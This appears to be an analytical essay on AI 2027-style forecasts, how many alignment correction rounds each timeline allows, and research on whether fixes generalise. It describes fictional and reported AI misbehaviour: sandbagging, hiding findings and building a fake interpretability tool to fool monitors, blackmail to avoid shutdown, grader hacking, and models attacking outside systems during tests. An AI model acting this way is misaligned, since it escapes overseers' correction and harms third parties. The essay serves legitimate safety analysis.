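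Agent-3, which automates coding, is misaligned but isn't plotting against anyone. It tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain, even when that differs from what is good. Early in training it sometimes makes up data. It seems to do this less as training goes on, because it has become either more honest or better at lying.

Months of testing don't establish whether Agent-3 has adopted the Spec. Its behavior is also consistent with having goals that will lead it to act differently once circumstances change, or with biding its time. Most of the people who know about Agent-3 accept that it has adopted the Spec, because they have no specific evidence for the worse explanations. People also need several days to check the work Agent-3 does in one day.

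Agent-3 then more or less tries to help align Agent-4, but it fails for the same reasons people failed with Agent-3. It can't reliably tell success from failure, and the company's leaders won't give up much performance for safety. Agent-4's training mostly rewards it for completing difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable subjects, the training can't distinguish an honest answer from one that only seems honest.

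Agent-4 ends up wanting to keep doing AI research, to gain knowledge and influence, and to avoid a shutdown. It understands that OpenBrain wants something else. It does most of its alignment research properly but holds back on the small part that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. (These particular goals are a guess. Lifland told AXRP that the team had given this kind of goal a probability of maybe 10% or 20%.)

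In September 2027, the safety team finds evidence, though not conclusive proof, that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its network, as if it had been deliberately doing them badly. Tools that detect broad themes in its thinking also keep finding deception and AI takeover, but they give false alarms. The team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. DeepCent, the leading Chinese project, is only two months behind.

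A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

### Losing sight of the reasoning

Agent-4 can hide its plans partly because nobody can read its thoughts. Many current models write out their reasoning while they work on a problem, and developers can read it. The AI Futures Project mentions that OpenAI's researchers caught a model cheating its grading system partly because it had written "let's hack".

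In the scenario, OpenBrain gives up this advantage in March 2027. Agent-3 can carry its internal state from one step of reasoning to the next without putting it into words. A word or word fragment holds about 17 bits of information, while the internal state consists of several thousand numbers, so the new method may transmit over 1,000 times as much. This lets Agent-3 reason for longer, but researchers can learn what it was thinking only by asking it or using limited tools. By September, Agent-4's internal language is as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people.

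The AI Futures Project considers this a turning point. It writes that if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the whole story would be more optimistic. The safety researcher Joshua Clymer used a similar turn in his 2025 story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*. His model starts out reasoning in English, and its thoughts become harder to understand as training makes them more efficient.

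Developers now appear to be gradually losing this advantage. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. The institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

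In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the company adds a new component and could take it out again. A company can't so easily remove a model's ability to work things out without writing them down, because that ability may be part of what makes the model capable. The institute's finding therefore suggests that people could become unable to see a model's reasoning even if no company adopts the new design the scenario forecasts, though it doesn't confirm that forecast.

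### If the race continues

If the committee keeps Agent-4 in use, OpenBrain edits the Spec and does a little retraining. The warning signs go away, but the underlying problem remains. The safety team has no further say and can only hope the fixes worked.

Agent-4 also has an alignment problem, because it has to make Agent-5 loyal to it. According to the AI Futures Project, it at first understands how AI goals work no better than people do. But it has 300,000 superhuman researchers working at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers and many Agent-3 copies whose judgment the researchers can't trust. Agent-4 isn't sure which of its conflicting drives are its real goals. It avoids the question by giving Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

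Agent-4 does most of this work openly, because learning to align Agent-5 to Agent-4 is very similar to learning to align it to the Spec. Agent-4 has to disguise only a few parts. The general plan of using one AI to align the next works in this ending, but it aligns Agent-5 to Agent-4 rather than to the Spec.

OpenBrain still uses older models to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak to follow what Agent-5 is doing, and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case, then falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. The AI Futures Project describes December 2027, when superintelligence arrives, as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control.

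### Going back to a system people can read

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain first cuts the link that lets Agent-4's copies share memories, so they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside experts, which quintuples its alignment expertise. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 from different weeks about the same research, and the copies contradict one another. It turns out that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to understand a neural network's internal processes, and was keeping this secret so it could use the knowledge on Agent-5. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

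The company then builds a series of replacements, which the AI Futures Project calls the Safer models:

| System | Date | Can people follow its reasoning? | Alignment | AI R&D uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | October 2027 | No | Works against OpenBrain | 70 |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | Yes | Misaligned, but people would notice a plot | 20 |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Yes | Aligned | About 70 |
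| Safer-3 | February 2028 | No, but Safer-2 can | Researchers accept the case that it is safe | 200 |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | No | Passes its tests, which AIs mostly wrote | Not given |

OpenBrain makes Safer-1 by returning to Agent-2's pretraining and removing the component that let Agent-3 and Agent-4 think without words. Safer-1 is misaligned because its training rewards much the same things as before, but people can read its thoughts and see exactly how its goals differ from the ones they intended.

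To build Safer-2, hundreds of researchers try different training methods, read the resulting models' thoughts, and change the method when the thoughts don't match the Spec. They train many misaligned models before they get an aligned one. Most of the alignment iterations in this ending happen between two named systems, so counting the named Safer models would miss them.

This is also where the story depends most on reading the models' thoughts correctly. OpenBrain avoids training its models to have nice-looking thoughts, because that would teach them to hide the bad ones. But if researchers try many methods and keep the one whose models seem best behaved, they may still select a method that produces misleading thoughts. This selection pressure is weaker than training on the thoughts directly, but it would grow with every method they tried.

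After Safer-2, people rely on a chain of AIs. Safer-2 can understand Safer-3, which uses a more advanced design like Agent-4's, and Safer-3 designs Safer-4. According to *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, AIs do all of the coding and most of the thinking because the same work would take hundreds of top human researchers many years. People still have to read the experiment reports and argue about them because they don't fully trust the AIs.

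This human check is very weak by Safer-4. Almost half a million copies do research at 40 times human speed, and the alignment team can't keep up. The safety case seems sound, but AIs wrote most of it. The researchers know they have only one chance, because if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it's too late. Some beg for more time but don't get it because DeepCent is close behind.

In both endings, people lose the ability to check the leading system directly. This happens with Agent-4 in September 2027 in one ending, and with Safer-3 in February 2028 in the other. The five months between those dates matter because OpenBrain uses them to build one system, Safer-2, that people can understand and have good reason to trust. If people have misjudged Safer-2, the mistake carries over to every later system.

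### How much of the good ending is luck?

The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. OpenBrain loses its lead while it trains Safer-1, and regains the lead because the US government effectively shuts down five rival American projects and sells OpenBrain most of their chips. That raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

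DeepCent has no such margin, so it doesn't stop when it suspects that its own AI is misaligned. It picks an alignment method that seems likely to work without reducing performance much, but the method fails. The good ending therefore still contains a misaligned superintelligence, which settles for a minority of the resources in space because Safer-4 is stronger.

Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried for a while to write a good ending in which alignment took longer than two or three months to solve. They couldn't make one seem realistic, because it required implausible cooperation between governments. He thought all the authors would agree that the people in the published ending couldn't be very confident of success. He also agreed, when asked, that humanity gets luckier in several places than it should.

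Alignment work takes a few months in this ending because the scenario's version of international politics would allow that much time. The scenario assumes that this is enough, and does not estimate how long alignment would actually take.

### Ten years instead of four months

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that includes the political assumptions left out of its first one. The group presents the scenario, which it calls Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040.

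*Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets each country take the time it needs to become confident that its systems are safe, without worrying that the other is cutting corners. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander writes that all AI chips would go to secure data centers that both countries could audit. He thinks controlling the supply of chips would be easy because only a few companies design or manufacture them.

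The deal changes alignment work in two main ways. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it bans rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, so progress continues closer to its historical pace. It also makes companies publish how they design, train and align their leading systems. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argues that they should disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. In *AI 2027*, about ten people inside one company have to judge Agent-4, whereas under Plan A researchers anywhere could look for mistakes.

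In *AI 2040*, AIs reach about the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and progress then pauses. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust the AIs in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. A co-author said in an online discussion that people would have a huge amount of time with roughly human-level AIs before this handover, and that many people would have access to them for years. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, by contrast, Safer-2 is the leading system for about a month.

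The same author accepted one serious objection. After the handover, AIs would have to answer philosophical questions that people haven't settled, and training may not make them good at this by default. The author called this a big concern and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

Another weakness is the sudden finish, which gives most of the world very little time, only two years, to understand why experts have started to trust AI, let alone agree to hand over control. Years of experience with weaker systems would help, but the public would still have to rely largely on the experts' judgment for the last and most important step.

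### Would the extra years be enough?

A reader responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that Plan A controls the wrong thing, because rules for giant data centers wouldn't stop researchers from discovering and publishing a training method efficient enough to produce superhuman systems on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, the opposite of Plan A's transparency.

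Another participant pointed out that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress by steering companies toward improving their systems mainly with more compute, which inspectors can count. One author replied to the reader that restrictions on speech would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety cases, but was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could limit the harm. Publication helps outsiders check alignment but also spreads methods that could make the deal collapse. Which effect matters more depends on whether there is a cheap way to build superintelligence.

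Someone else then objected that if the US and Chinese governments both knew of an extremely efficient method and kept it from the public, either could secretly use it. The reader who had proposed the restrictions didn't claim to have solved this problem, and valued them mainly as a way to delay superintelligence.

Some participants preferred a longer delay, of 25 years or more, which *AI 2040* includes as an alternative called Plan S. The report treats it as a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. One supporter proposed using the time to make humans more intelligent, because alignment might be far beyond present researchers. The author who replied thought it was almost impossible to raise intelligence greatly across the whole population within 30 years. This disagreement is partly about how hard alignment is. Plan A may provide enough time if alignment needs a decade of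 careful experiments on human-level AI. If it needs better researchers than now exist, ten years of access to such systems could leave the main problem unsolved.

The authors don't think Plan A is safe. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not under the current race. These are personal estimates, with no past case to test them against.

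Most of the extra decade also comes before the final step. People could spend years studying human-level systems. But if Kokotajlo is right that research would move faster after a long pause, they might then have only a short time to find out whether what they learned applies to much more capable systems, unless the governments keep limiting the pace after 2040.

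## How many rounds of alignment correction does each forecast allow?

The length of the gap limits how many times developers can find and fix a flaw in an AI before superintelligence arrives. In one round of correction (an alignment iteration), developers detect a flaw, work out its cause, change the training, train a system with the change, and verify that the fix worked. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process as standard at Anthropic. Researchers there test possible causes with experiments, look for a fix that also works on tests unlike the training data, then apply it to a large training run and watch for surprises.

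### Dividing the gap by the length of a round

If each round begins as soon as the last one ends, then:

maximum number of rounds = length of the gap / length of one round

| Gap | 3-month rounds | 6-month rounds | 12-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months (*AI 2027*) | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 years (Lifland's median) | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 years (roughly Lifland's 80th percentile) | 40 | 20 | 10 |

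The round lengths are illustrations. With 12-month rounds, superintelligence in *AI 2027* would arrive before developers had finished their first correction.

One real round of alignment correction took about six months. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. It released Claude Opus 4 in May and Opus 4.5 in November, and Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the same tests. Between those releases, Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

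Detecting a flaw can take longer than that. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside companies' systems during a cybersecurity test that Anthropic's testing partner had accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic didn't discover this until August, because its first search of the records had missed it.

The figures in the table are therefore upper limits, which developers would reach only if every fix worked and no time passed between rounds. They can work on several flaws at once, which gives them more fixes but not more chances to learn from one fix before trying the next.

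### If AI shortens the rounds

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether AI models, which already help build their successors, can also speed up alignment research. The answer could greatly change the number of correction rounds. If AI sped up correction as much as it sped up the rest of the research, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 118 human-only years would allow 236 six-month rounds in less than a year of calendar time. With no speedup, a nine-month gap would allow one and a half rounds.

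AI can already do part of a round quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce one known failure, such as deception or flattery, in a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, got a score from a separate evaluator, and then tried again.

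The agents found fixes for all ten failures, and the fixes also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150.

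But Chen and colleagues gave the agents a list of failures and reliable ways to measure them. When agents optimized for a single benchmark, their fixes didn't generalize, so people first had to understand the problem well enough to measure it in several ways. Anthropic's testers had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, so no agent could have optimized for that test.

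Suppose a round normally takes six months and AI makes some of the steps instantaneous. The remaining steps set the limit:

| Gap | No speedup | Half of each round becomes instant | Nine tenths becomes instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.5 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 years | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 10 years | 20 | 40 | 200 |

Even in the last column, developers have only about 18 days per round for everything AI can't speed up, such as noticing an unexpected flaw or deciding whether to trust a fix.

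### If only new systems count

Some flaws might come from pretraining and require a new base model. If each system takes three months to pretrain and two months of later work, the forecasts allow at most 1, 4 or 24 chances to correct such flaws. Faster diagnosis wouldn't raise those numbers.

Counting releases gives much higher figures. According to Latent Space's *Claude Code’s Next Era* (2026), Anthropic released at least one new Claude model a month from June to September 2026. At one a month, the gaps would allow 9, 24 and 120 releases, but a release completes a round only if developers have corrected something and checked the result.

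The blackmail problem suggests that later training can sometimes correct what a model learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4's safety training mostly covered chat conversations, so when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic could reduce the problem by training the existing base model further.

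### One small step at a time

Developers who hope to use AI for alignment don't expect to correct superintelligence directly. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave mid-2027 as the target date for the plan of the OpenAI team he led with Sutskever. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, but using AI for alignment is still the basis of most hopes for a short gap.

The plan is appealing because, if each system helps align the next, people only have to align the first one, whose work they can still check. Each new system can also do more of the alignment research, so research capacity grows as the problem gets harder.

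On the AXRP podcast, Lifland gave reasons why AIs might find aligning their successors easier than people do. He guessed that Agent-4, in *AI 2027*, puts at least 1,000 times as much thought into the task as people could. Passing on its own goals might also be easier for an AI than instilling different ones is for people. And if an AI improved itself gradually, it might be able to check at each stage that its goals hadn't changed. But these advantages would help a misaligned AI just as much as an aligned one, so the first system in the chain has to have the right goals.

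Yudkowsky and Soares think all these rounds still lead up to a single decisive attempt. A related problem could start earlier, once an AI can reliably deceive its testers. Developers could then complete the other four steps of a round but could no longer trust the result of the fifth. One researcher interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) said that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many current safety methods will then stop working.

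A monitor can also fail when the model isn't trying to deceive it. In another of the accidental internet incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed this, because the reasoning led them to classify the upload as no risk to real systems. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behavior. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight.

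Supporters of the step-by-step plan can reply that testers only have to stay ahead of the next system, with help from the last one they trusted, rather than outthink superintelligence. Testers can also look inside the model. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses partly on this kind of monitoring because models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

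Critics can answer that the last trusted system may have an unnoticed flaw. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks where people can't reliably spot their mistakes, and judging whether a smarter AI is honest is one of those tasks.

On either view, correction rounds are much more useful before an AI can fool its testers. If an AI gains that ability six months into a nine-month gap, developers running three-month rounds get two useful corrections instead of three. None of the forecasts includes a date for when this will happen.

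### Do corrections carry over?

The step-by-step plan depends on fixes working outside the situations developers tested. Kutasov and colleagues examined this with Claude models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blackmail scenarios, so the models couldn't have read about them. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios, then compared several kinds of extra training. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

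| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more of the AI's ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

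The advice examples were much less like the tests, because the person had to make the decision and the AI only discussed it. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the tests, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

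Training directly on scenarios like the test, by contrast, improved the test score without reducing misbehavior in separate audits. Such a round of correction can be worse than none, because it removes the warning sign while most of the problem remains.

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, which show that some training carries over to some very different tests, but it is a reason not to assume that a typical correction will.

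The cybersecurity incidents are further evidence of this. Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both attacked real systems. Anthropic attributes the attacks to more severe forms of two flaws it already knew about, recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the model continue its task. Its tests before release had not shown that the flaws were this serious.

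Later models did better. In a simulated version of one such exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause, though it suspects changes to its training helped. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated, so the results may not show what they would do on the real internet.

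A fix can also have different effects on different systems. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Developers who change the earlier stages of training may therefore have to recheck old fixes. Chen and colleagues had more encouraging results when they applied their agents' methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, but even those models were far smaller than the leading ones.

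None of these experiments covers the change that matters most, which is going from chatbot to running the world. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a network to recognize forks. Most safety tests are like showing the network a new fork of a familiar design, while this change is more like showing it a two-pronged wooden fork from a strange angle. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may become less effective as models become more capable, although they haven't yet seen this happen.

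### Systems that never leave the company

Companies can build new generations without releasing them. More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. Some think companies should stop training new models.

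Keeping a model internal removes one way to detect flaws, because the public uses AI in many situations that testers don't think of. A company could also use a series of unreleased models, each helping to build and align the next, before outsiders had studied any of them. There would be more generations, but fewer chances to find mistakes in each.

Internal use can still reveal flaws. Anthropic found its four incidents in records of its own tests, and one involved a research model it had never released. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. But those tests had already harmed outside companies, and Mills reports that unreleased models also hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's spokesperson cited new safety requirements that could slow its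 releases.

### Many small jumps or a few large ones

Suppose two companies cover the same distance from automated research to superintelligence, one in a single jump and the other in ten equal jumps. Whether the second company is safer depends on how the risk of an uncorrectable failure changes with the size of a jump. If the single jump has a 50% chance of failure, some invented cases show the range:

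| How risk depends on the jump | Risk of each small jump | Total risk over ten jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the square of its size | 0.5% | 5% |
| Proportional to its size | 5% | 40% |
| The same 10% each time, however small | 10% | 65% |
| All in the jump that first makes takeover possible | 50% once, otherwise zero | 50% |

The case for small steps assumes something like the first row, where lessons carry over much better between similar systems. Yudkowsky and Soares's view is closer to the last row. The third row could apply if every handover from one AI to the next gives a hidden flaw another chance to get through.

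Small jumps also help less if they come too quickly. In a nine-month gap, ten equal jumps would be 27 days apart. If each round of correction took three months, three more systems would arrive before developers had finished correcting the first. Completing a round after every jump would take at least 30 months, which is more than three times the gap in *AI 2027* and six months longer than Lifland's median.
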